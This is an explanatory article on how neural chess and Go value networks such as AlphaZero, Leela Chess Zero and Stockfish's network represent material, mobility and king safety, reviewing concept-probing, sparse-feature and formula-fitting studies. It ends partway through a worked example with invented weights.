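# Material and Mobility in Neural Chess and Go Value Networks

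## What does a value network compute, and what are material and mobility?

A value network is the part of a game-playing neural network that takes a position and predicts the result of the game. The best-known ones belong to AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go; Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program with a similar design; and KataGo, which plays Go. All three learned by playing against themselves, without being told what a piece is worth. Researchers have nevertheless found material and mobility represented inside the chess networks. Material is the stock of pieces each side has left, usually counted as a weighted difference between the two sides. Mobility is the number of useful squares a side's pieces can move to, compared with the opponent's. Yet these programs readily give up material, which raises the question of how much an extra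 piece adds to the predicted chance of winning by itself, and how much its effect depends on the rest of the position.

### Why pieces matter

In chess, two players, White and Black, take turns moving on a board of 64 squares. Each starts with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. A piece captures by moving onto an enemy piece's square, which removes that piece from the game. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. Many games end in a draw. Captures earn no points, so a player who is a queen and two rooks behind can still win by giving checkmate.

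Pieces matter because they attack and defend. An extra rook takes escape squares from the enemy king, and an extra pawn can reach the far end of the board and become a queen. A lead in material therefore usually leads to checkmate, provided the leader's own king survives that long. Mobility matters for a similar reason, since a rook shut in behind its own pawns hardly takes part in the game. Both advantages depend on king safety, meaning how well a side's king is protected from attack.

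Chess players have long valued a pawn at roughly 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5, and a queen at 9. University students still learn these values, for instance from the course notes in *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026).

### Evaluation by formula

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, showed how a machine could use such prices. As Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out, every chess position is in principle won, drawn or lost, so a perfect evaluation would need only three values: +1, 0 and −1. Working them out would mean following some 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play. Shannon therefore proposed an approximate score, positive when White stands better:

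$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,\Delta B + 3\,\Delta N + \Delta P$$
$$\qquad -\;0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

Each Δ stands for White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is the difference in queens. K, R, B, N and P are kings, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all of which are weak, and M is the number of legal moves a side has. Shannon represented checkmate by giving the king a weight of 200, which exceeds all the other terms together. Mobility gets only a small bonus. Ten extra legal moves make up for one pawn, and twenty make up for giving a rook for a knight. Shannon called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

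He also gave two warnings. The piece values hold "other things being equal (!)", and such principles are only statistically valid, so particular positions can be exceptions. The formula also applies only to quiet positions. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is a queen ahead for one move, and the score at that moment is meaningless. The machine therefore has to look ahead until the captures are over, apply the formula there, and choose the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent will reply as well as possible. This looking ahead is called search.

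For more than sixty years the strongest chess programs elaborated on this design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of Stockfish, an open-source program, that won the main computer championship in 2016. Stockfish turned a position *s* into a long list of hand-written features φ(*s*), multiplied each feature by a weight, and added up the products: *v* = φ(*s*)ᵀ*w*. Its programmers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

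The 2016 version, Stockfish 8, has had a second career as a measuring instrument. Researchers compute its separate terms for a position and then check whether a neural network contains the same information. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a study whose authors include the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, chose this version because chess writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. These are the terms that matter most:

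| Stockfish 8 term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | A set value for each piece, which shifts with the phase of the game |
| Imbalance | Combinations of piece types, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| Mobility | The number of squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | Enemy pieces bearing on the squares around the king, the pawns sheltering it, and similar factors |
| Threats | Undefended pieces, pawn advances that would hit a more valuable piece, and the like |
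| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, with a bonus that grows as they near promotion |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops in the centre of a side's own half |
| Total | The whole evaluation |

Each term has a value for White, a value for Black and a difference between the two. Stockfish 8 also computes a middlegame and an endgame value for each and blends them according to how far the game has gone, so even in a hand-written program the material value of a piece is not quite constant. McGrath and colleagues also used the plain 1-3-3-5-9 count, and the two measures can give different results for the same network.

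Chess programs traditionally reported their evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +3.00 could mean an extra knight, or equal material and a strong attack. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has instead scaled its evaluations so that +1 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

### Training on the result alone

AlphaZero has no such formula. Its network receives the position as a stack of 8×8 grids, twelve of which mark where each kind of piece stands for each side. Other grids encode the preceding positions and details such as castling rights. The input therefore shows how many knights are on the board, but it doesn't include a knight's conventional value of 3. The network's value head outputs a single number *v* between −1 and +1, the expected result of the game for the side to move, and its policy head outputs a probability **p**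 for every possible move.

Training starts with a network that has random parameters and plays against itself, running a Monte Carlo tree search before every move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path of moves, favouring moves that have had few visits, that the policy head rates as likely, and that have led to high values. When the path ends, the value head scores the final position, and the search averages that score into the value of every move along the path. After many simulations (800 in the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied), the search returns the share of visits each move received, **π**, and the program plays one of the often-visited moves.

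At the end of the game the rules supply the result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, then adjusts the network to lower this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the value head to predict the game's actual result. The second trains the policy head to match the search's visit counts, so that the network learns to predict without searching what the search took hundreds of simulations to find. The third keeps the parameters θ small. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

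Capturing a piece earns no reward during training. A knight won on move 20 affects the value head's training only through the result on move 60. If positions with an extra knight lead to wins more often than similar positions without one, a network that raises *v* for the extra knight makes smaller errors, so gradient descent pushes the network to raise it. The value head can learn to use material and mobility only if they help predict the result, or help predict moves, since the value and policy heads share the body of the network.

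AlphaZero's value head decided some of the game results it was trained on. In the runs that McGrath and colleagues describe, AlphaZero played only 20% of its games to the end. In the other 80%, a side resigned once the value head put its expected score at 5% or less. If the network resigned every position in which it had no queen, those games would count as losses and reinforce its low estimate of such positions. The 20% of games played to the end counteract this feedback.

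The result the value head predicts also depends on who is playing. Shannon's perfect evaluation allows only +1, 0 and −1, because perfect players always win a won position. AlphaZero's *v* falls between these values because its training games come from fallible play, in which similar positions lead to different results. A value of +0.4 therefore estimates how well AlphaZero does against itself, and it applies to other opponents only to the extent that they play like AlphaZero.

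After 700,000 training steps, AlphaZero played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Most studies of AlphaZero's internals examine the network without the search.

### The programs in 2026

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders know it from its papers and published games. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation whose design has since changed. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built on a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Its value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Using networks of this kind, Leela finished ahead of Stockfish to win several online tournaments.

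Stockfish remains the strongest chess program overall, though it has abandoned the approach that Shannon began. The Stockfish team removed the last hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, and for Stockfish 19 it used a strong Leela network to score the hundreds of billions of positions in the training data. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish won its twelfth title in a row at the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2026. Chessdom noted that Leela missed that final after many seasons of meeting Stockfish there. KataGo, a free and widely used Go program that the programmer David Wu released in 2019, follows AlphaZero's recipe with additions, including a prediction of who will control each point of the board at the end of the game.

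### Context-free and conditional value

Shannon's sum gives a knight 3 points whatever the other terms are. A neural network is under no such restriction, and a small formula makes the difference exact. Let *p* be White's probability of winning. The win log-odds are log(*p*/(1−*p*)), the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning. They are 0 at 50%, about 1.5 at 82% and about −1.5 at 18%. Let *M* be White's lead in material, in piece points, and let *A* be the strength of White's attack on the black king, with 0 for no attack. One possible evaluation adds the two:

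$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_M M + w_A A$$

Another also contains their product:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_M M + w_A A + w_{MA}\,M A$$

The context-free value of material is the part of its contribution that doesn't depend on the rest of the position, *w<sub>M</sub>M*, and its conditional value is the part that does, here *w<sub>MA</sub>MA*. Material has only context-free value in the first formula. In the second, a point of material is worth *w<sub>M</sub>* + *w<sub>MA</sub>A*, which rises or falls with the attack.

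McGrath and colleagues approximate AlphaZero's value head with a formula of the first type, *v* ≈ tanh(**w**·**c** + *b*), where **c** is a list of features such as material and mobility, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and +1. Applying the inverse of tanh to *v* gives half the logarithm of (1+*v*)/(1−*v*), which is half the win log-odds if draws are ignored. The weights **w** are therefore half the corresponding log-odds weights.

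Here is an example with invented numbers: *w<sub>M</sub>* = 0.5, *w<sub>A</sub>* = 0.8 and *w<sub>MA</sub>* = −0.1, again without draws.

| Position for White | *M* | *A* | Without product | With product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, no attack | 0 | 0 | 0.0 (50%) | 0.0 (50%) |
| Knight down, no attack | −3 | 0 | −1.5 (18%) | −1.5 (18%) |
| Level, strong attack | 0 | 3 | 2.4 (92%) | 2.4 (92%) |
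| Knight down, strong attack | −3 | 3 | 0.9 (71%) | 1.8 (86%) |

Without the product, losing the knight lowers the log-odds by 1.5 whether or not White is attacking. The probability falls by 32 percentage points in the quiet position and 21 in the attacking one, but only because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 100%. Using log-odds avoids mistaking that effect for a real dependence on context. With the product, losing the knight lowers the log-odds by 1.5 in the quiet position but only 0.6 in the attacking one.

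The split depends on where the scale for *A* begins. If a researcher measured the attack from a typical strength of 2 instead of from 0, the second formula would make the same predictions, but the weight on material by itself would be 0.3 instead of 0.5. A figure for context-free value therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline position.

A sacrifice is a line of play in which a side lets its material fall below where it started. Suppose White can give up the knight to get the strong attack, moving from the first row of the table to the last. White's chances rise under both formulas, from 50% to 71% under one and to 86% under the other. Even a program that assigned knights a single fixed value would sacrifice one whenever the attack was worth more. Telling the two formulas apart requires removing the same knight in a quiet position and in an attacking one, and comparing the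 drops in log-odds.

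## Do chess networks represent material, mobility and king safety?

AlphaZero's input shows where every piece stands, so anyone who has it can count the material or the squares a rook attacks. Researchers wanted to know whether training leads the network to calculate such quantities itself and represent them in a form that later layers can use. Their main tool is the concept probe, a small model trained to predict a concept, such as a position's mobility score, from the network's activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next). Probes can predict material from the activations of both AlphaZero's network and Stockfish's. King safety is harder to test for, partly because chess has no agreed formula for it.

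### How the probes work

McGrath and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2022) define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple one is "has both bishops", which is either 1 or 0. They took the graded concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation terms and wrote 116 more concepts for features such as forks (one piece attacking two at once), pins (a piece that can't move without exposing another behind it) and pawn weaknesses.

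The procedure runs as follows:

1. The team drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicate positions. It then sampled 100,000 positions for training the probes, 30,000 for tuning them and 30,000 for testing them.
2. It ran each position through the network and recorded the activations at the end of each of the 20 blocks that make up the network's body. A block produces an 8×8 grid with 256 channels, or 16,384 numbers.
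3. For one concept and one block, it fitted a weighted sum of those numbers, **w**ᵀ**z** + *b*, to the concept's value *c*.
4. It measured how well the fitted sum predicted the concept on the test positions.

The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda |b|$$

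The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe is sparse and can use only a small part of the activations. The probe has to be weak because a powerful one could compute mobility from the piece positions by itself, and its success would then not be evidence that the network represents mobility.

For graded concepts the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

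where *ĉ* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the team balanced the positions and rescaled accuracy in the same spirit, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this analysis on copies of the network saved over a million training steps. They plotted the scores by block and training step in what they call a what-when-where plot, which shows what the network represents, when in training it appears, and where in the network. Using the same set of human positions for every copy makes the scores comparable across training. Positions from AlphaZero's own games would have changed as the program improved, so a better score might have come from the different positions.

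A high probe score alone is weak evidence that a network represents a concept, because the board already determines every concept's value. The network's blocks can make information about material easier to extract, but they can't add to what the input contains. One control therefore trains the same probes on the input grids and counts only the network's improvement over those scores. Another trains probes to predict random numbers, to check that a good fit reflects the concept rather than the probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels.

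### What AlphaZero's network contains

Stockfish 8's total evaluation is hard to predict because it combines all the other terms. Probes predict it very poorly early in training, but their accuracy begins to rise after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, *r*² is above 0.75 from block 10 onwards, which means the probe's squared error is less than a quarter of the error from always guessing the average. The score levels off at around 128,000 steps. Probe accuracy for many other concepts begins to rise near 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening moves are also changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar plots.

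Kramnik's judgment of the games fits this timetable. Before seeing the measurements, he reviewed random samples of 100 games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and the one from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he thought the main improvement was in king safety. Mobility and king safety also start to help predict the value head's output at about 32,000 steps, when many of these concepts become readable in at least some blocks.

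Probes detect whether a side can capture the enemy queen more accurately with depth through the early blocks. This is partly because each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several of them to connect a bishop in one corner with a queen in the opposite corner. Accuracy on threatened checkmates keeps improving through the whole network. These include the opponent's threats, so the network represents at least one move ahead without any search.

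Probes generally do badly on pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. The sparsity penalty may be the reason, since there are more pawns than other pieces and a sparse probe can't use information about all of them. Probes also have difficulty predicting Stockfish's overall threat score, although they predict specific threats easily. The overall score depends on the weight Stockfish gives each threat, so a network could represent every threat on the board but weight them differently.

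### Why some readings fade in later blocks

In a well-trained network, probes predict Stockfish's terms for material, imbalance and threats best from an early block, and their scores unexpectedly drop sharply in later blocks. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information in further calculations and then discard it, or may keep it in a nonlinear form that a weighted sum can't recover. In either case, they think these quantities are probably intermediate results that later blocks use without passing them directly to the value or policy head.

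The result for material depends on which version is probed. Stockfish's material term, the one that fades, adjusts the value of each piece to the position. With a plain count, each side's total is readable everywhere, including from the raw input, but the difference between the two sides becomes readable only after training, and more so with depth. Since a sparse probe can use only a few activations, the later blocks must hold that difference in compact form. AlphaZero's network therefore does keep track of who is ahead in material, and only Stockfish's particular way of adjusting piece values fades.

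In a later experiment, reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then restore it. It restored positions with 99.7% accuracy, so the 32 numbers must have contained simple facts such as whether White has a queen. Yet a linear probe on those numbers got worse at detecting the queen as training continued. A small neural network used as a probe followed the true trend much better. The setting is artificial and the network is much smaller than AlphaZero's, but the experiment shows that a linear probe's score can fall while the information is still there. For AlphaZero, the evidence is consistent with either reading.

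### The queen that could be taken

McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of errors, about 15 of 30,000 test positions, made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 of the fully trained network. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often without losing anything in return.

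The two programs search differently, which explains the pattern. Stockfish, like Shannon's machine, applies its formula only after the captures are over, so the formula doesn't have to account for the queen being about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the next capture. The network represents something closer to the material a side is about to have than to the material on the board.

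The example came from the first combination of concept, block and training step the team tried, so they had not searched for a striking one. Still, it covers only a dozen extreme positions and one type of capture. Most of the probe's errors may simply be due to a poor fit.

### Stockfish's own network

From version 12, Stockfish could evaluate positions with a small neural network. Version 14.1 still included the older hand-written formula, so the two could be compared directly. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed the network's input and first hidden layer for the terms of that formula, using 100,000 positions from a dataset that Leela had generated. They stopped at the first hidden layer because the network then splits into eight branches, each handling positions with a different number of pieces left.

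Every concept was easier to read after the first layer than from the input. The gain was largest for the term that scales down an advantage in endgames that are hard to win, which became more than four times as readable. Space hardly gained. When Pálsson and Björnsson split the positions by the number of pieces left, material was readable at every stage. King safety and threats matched the network poorly throughout, though somewhat better when most of the pieces were on the board and again near the end of the game.

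The network still appears to take king safety into account. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the formula and the network disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The network was better at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, even when the threat would take several moves to carry out. The formula often overrated the danger of an immediate rook or queen attack on the king. Pálsson and Björnsson concluded that the network evaluates king safety in its own, better way, which doesn't correspond to Stockfish's definition. Because they analysed selected positions by hand, their evidence supports this general conclusion more than any particular account of how the network evaluates king safety.

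McGrath and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's network represents threats because it is also trained to predict moves. Stockfish's network detects threats even though it has no policy head to predict moves.

### A larger transformer and shuffled starting positions

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a very different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that reaches grandmaster level without search. It takes a position as a string of text and estimates how good a proposed move is. They tested it for six strategic ideas, using positions that chess experts had already labelled. None of the six is material or king safety. The closest to mobility is control of open files and diagonals, the lines along which rooks and bishops move freely.

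They tried three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. In the early layers, the best probe recognised most of the ideas with 80 to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65%, not far above guessing. They describe the later layers as increasingly alien to human thinking. The experiments with AlphaZero and the compressed positions suggest, more modestly, that later layers store the same information differently or no longer need it.

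The team also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each side's back row at the start of the game. The shuffle makes memorised openings useless and leaves the rules of movement alone. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each idea, and the team tried the probes it had trained on ordinary chess. These are the results for the most accurate type of probe:

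| Idea | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

The abstract gives the loss of accuracy on Chess960 as 10 to 20%, but accuracies fall by 1 to 12 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. Lomasov and colleagues interpret the loss as a sign that the network has memorised patterns without grasping the ideas behind them. The network also plays much worse at Chess960, which fits their view. But the probes were trained on ordinary positions, and a probe for knight outposts may partly rely on pawn formations that usually accompany outposts in those positions. Its accuracy would then drop in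 Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well in both games.

New probes trained only on Chess960 positions often did worse than the transferred ones. This result is inconclusive because it could come from too little data. There were only 240 positions, so cross-validation left 192 for training a probe with 1,024 activations as possible inputs.

### Looking for features without naming them first

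A probe can find only the concepts its designer thought of. With sparse-feature methods, researchers instead break the activations into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which can be active at once. They then look at the positions that activate each feature to work out what it responds to.

An early attempt to find such features in Leela had modest results. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained a sparse autoencoder on pairs of positions, one from a good line of play and one from a worse line, to try to isolate features that distinguish good plans. One feature seemed to concern the safety of pieces. In one position it responded to the king, a customary safe square for the king, and the path between them. Another feature seemed to mark threats by a rook. Poupart chose these examples by hand, and broader tests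 gave weak results. A classifier using all the features separated good lines from bad ones with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 0.58, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, went much further with a Leela transformer called BT4. Their transcoders imitate the network's fully connected layers. For an input **x**, a transcoder computes

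$$\mathbf{z} = \text{Top-}K(W_E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_D$$

It keeps only the *K* largest feature activations in **z**, sets the others to zero, and learns to make **ŷ** match the real layer's output. A companion method does the same for the attention layers, which carry information between squares. The network handles each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers can see which square activates a feature.

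They then wrote a rule for what each of a set of features seemed to detect and tested it. Precision is the share of a feature's activations for which the rule holds. Recall is the share of the cases covered by the rule in which the feature is active. Here are some of the features nearest to material, mobility, king safety and the evaluation itself:

| What the feature detects | Precision | Recall |
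|---|---|---|
| A pawn of the side to move | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares a bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares a knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares next to the enemy king where the queen could give check | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| An enemy queen's threat of mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A predicted value above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
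| A predicted value below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

These features look like components of Stockfish's terms. They mark the pieces, the squares they can reach and the points where a king is exposed, but none of the published features adds these up into a material balance, a mobility score or a king-safety score. Such totals may exist among the features Lin and colleagues did not describe. Recall may be low because the network splits one human idea among several narrower features. For example, the rule for a queen's mating threat may cover ten kinds of threat, of which this feature detects one.

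Lin and colleagues also changed features and measured the effect, which a probe can't do. In their main example, White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Without search, BT4 gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, behind another capture at 35.8%. When the researchers cut the bishop's influence on h7 from three attention features, the mating move's probability fell to 23.4%, and a stronger version of the intervention lowered it to 0.7%. The probability also fell, to 9.3%, when they copied a feature for "defended by the enemy rook" onto h7, which the rook does not defend.

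Their most surprising result involves a white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the mate. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board instead raised it to 91.7%. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and the researchers traced part of the effect to a feature linked to queen exchanges. Without that protection, the network is more likely to move the queen. A feature that only detects a pawn can therefore affect the choice of move because of what the pawn defends.

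This is a close reading of one position, with a few others in support. It shows that the network uses these features to choose moves, but not how much they add to the predicted result, because the effects were measured on move probabilities and not on the value head.

Monroe and colleagues used the same family of transformers to build Maia-3, which predicts human players' moves, and found features for forks and pins in it. Maia-3 takes a player's skill rating as an input. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised this rating from 700 to 2500 without changing the network's weights. At each of 19 ratings, Litman removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured the effect on a chosen move. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered were in deeper layers on average. For knight forks, their average depth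 increased at all 18 steps, by a total of 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. The layer shown in a what-when-where plot may therefore depend on the network's input as well as its weights.

### Readable and used

A probe can succeed because the network represents a concept, or because it represents something that usually accompanies the concept. Even if the network does represent the concept, the probe's score doesn't show that the value head depends on it.

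Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. The researchers probed for nine patterns that Hex players learn, including the bridge, a pair of cells that stay connected because the player can answer either attempt to cut them. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way and retrained the probes. Scrambled boards contain the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns, so the researchers credited each concept only with the accuracy above this control.

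Lovering and colleagues then tested whether the program acted on what the probes had found. For each connecting pattern, they built 100 positions that the player could win only by using the pattern correctly. By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did less well with dead cells. A dead cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, so playing there wastes a move. Probes detected dead cells less accurately than the connecting patterns, and the fully trained program still played into them in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move if the result stays the same; the same weak incentive applies in chess.

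The Hex study also found that the program's behaviour improved before probe accuracy did. Search could use a pattern before the network had learned it, so good play by the complete program is weak evidence about what the network alone represents. Patterns that could win immediately were most readable in the last layers, while those that mattered only in the long run were most readable in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues noticed a similar split in AlphaZero's chess network, where check is clearest in late layers and material imbalance in early ones. They guess that immediate matters feed directly into the choice of move, but they did not test this or change a representation to see whether the behaviour changed with it.

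Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) measured a concept's importance more directly, by retraining Stockfish's network without it. To hide the bishop pair, for example, they removed every training position in which only one side had two bishops. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the normal one. The version without the queen advantage (only one side has a queen) was rated 31.6 Elo points lower, equivalent to scoring about 45.5% against the normal version. The drop was 21.7 points for the bishop pair and 10.0 for the knight pair. For an invented concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, it was 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

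Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well in the normal network, although one was worth twice as much in playing strength. Across the six concepts tested, a linear probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the Elo loss. The drop in a neural-network probe's accuracy after the concept had been hidden during training correlated more strongly, at 0.92. Six concepts are few for a correlation, but the bishop and knight pairs alone show that concepts can be about equally easy to detect and still differ in importance.

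Removing positions before retraining also removes whatever else tends to occur in them, so part of the Elo loss may come from losing other knowledge. McGrath and colleagues point out that changing one concept on the board usually changes others. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Editing the activations directly avoids that problem, but it can put the network in a state that no real position produces, where its output may mean little.

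## How well do material and mobility predict the network's evaluation?

McGrath and colleagues reversed the probing procedure and tried to predict the value head's output from human concepts. When the formula uses only piece counts, its weights are close to the piece values that beginners learn. When it also includes mobility and king safety, these gain influence later in training than material does. The weights are harder to interpret than they look, because a side with more pieces usually has more mobility too.

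### Fitting a formula to the value head

The fit uses the same additive formula as before, *v̂* = tanh(**w**·**c** + *b*). AlphaZero's value head also ends with a weighted sum and a tanh. The formula copies this last step, but its inputs are five or six human concepts instead of the network's activations. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights **w** and the constant *b* to minimise the average absolute error,

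$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left|\hat{v}_n - v_n\right|$$

over 100,000 positions from human games, and set aside 30,000 more for testing. They avoided squared error, the more common choice, because it systematically underestimated the piece weights.

The study repeated the fit for copies of the network saved at different points in training. Its 2022 version averages over three training runs that started from different random parameters.

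The formula is fitted to the network's evaluation, not to game results, so a perfect fit would also reproduce AlphaZero's mistakes. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) earlier used piece counts to predict the results of AlphaZero's games against itself, and the piece values it found for ordinary chess were also close to the conventional ones.

### Piece counts alone

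In the simplest fit, **c** contains five numbers: how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the side to move has than its opponent. McGrath and colleagues used only positions in which at least one of these numbers was not zero. When all five are zero, the weights have no effect on the prediction, so the position can't help determine the weights.

Each weight was divided by the pawn's weight, so that a pawn equals 1 as in the conventional scale. As AlphaZero learned from game results, the other weights settled near their conventional values by about 128,000 training steps.

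However, dividing by the pawn's weight removes the overall scale, so the published ratios don't show how much a pawn changes the expected result. Suppose one network has a pawn weight of 0.1 and a queen weight of 0.9, and another has 0.2 and 1.8. A queen is worth nine pawns in both, but an extra pawn raises the first network's evaluation from 0 to about 0.10 and the second's to about 0.20.

### Six concepts over the course of training

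The larger fit uses six of Stockfish 8's terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. McGrath and colleagues divided each term by its standard deviation across positions. Each weight is therefore the change inside the tanh when its term rises by one standard deviation, which puts the six weights on the same scale.

| Concept | Weight first differs reliably from zero | What happens later |
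|---|---|---|
| Material | 2,000 steps | Mostly learned between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, then refined |
| Space | 2,000 steps | Stays comparatively low |
| Mobility, king safety, threats | After 8,000 steps | Increase substantially from 32,000 steps |
| Imbalance | 32,000 steps | Minimal, and soon back to about zero |

The 2021 version by McGrath and colleagues gave a simpler timeline, in which the network began to use material at 16,000 steps, then mobility, king safety and threats at 32,000, with space emerging late. The dates probably differ because the 2022 version reports when each weight became statistically distinguishable from zero, which can happen while the weight is still tiny. In both versions, material gains substantial weight before mobility and king safety do.

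According to Doggers in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, material's weight rises during training, levels off and then declines while mobility and king safety gain weight. An article from ChessBase, whose archive supplied the human games, gives the same account.

The decline in material's weight may reflect AlphaZero moving away from Stockfish's way of valuing pieces rather than giving material less importance. The fit uses Stockfish's material term, which becomes harder to decode from the network's later blocks, while the plain piece count can still be decoded. Some of material's earlier weight in the fit may also have shifted to mobility and king safety, which often accompany a lead in material.

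Games between the saved copies are consistent with the same order. The copy from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, and the copy from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought the 32,000-step copy underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and by then king safety was gaining weight in the fit.

Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics, which win material or give checkmate within a few moves, before slower positional play. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had the copies play each other in 100 games from each of ten sharp and ten quiet openings. The copy from 64,000 steps was 365 Elo points stronger than the one from 32,000 in the sharp openings and 343 points stronger in the quiet ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 points in the sharp openings and 123 in the quiet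 ones. The differences between sharp and quiet openings are small, and they call them circumstantial evidence.

Their plots show the size of the weights, which establishes when each concept became useful for predicting the evaluation. They don't show how far the formula's predictions are from the value head's output, so they don't establish how much of the evaluation the six concepts explain together.

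### A worked prediction

As an example with invented weights, suppose one standard deviation of material is about a knight, and the side to move is a knight down but has active pieces and an attack.

| Concept | Weight | Value in this position | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.45 | −1.0 | −0.450 |
| Mobility | 0.25 | +1.2 | +0.300 |
| King safety | 0.25 | +1.5 | +0.375 |
| Threats | 0.20 | +0.5 | +0.100 |
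| Space | 0.05 | +1.0 | +0.050 |
| Imbalance | 0.00 | −0.5 | 0.000 |
| Constant *b* | | | +0.050 |
| Total | | | +0.425 |

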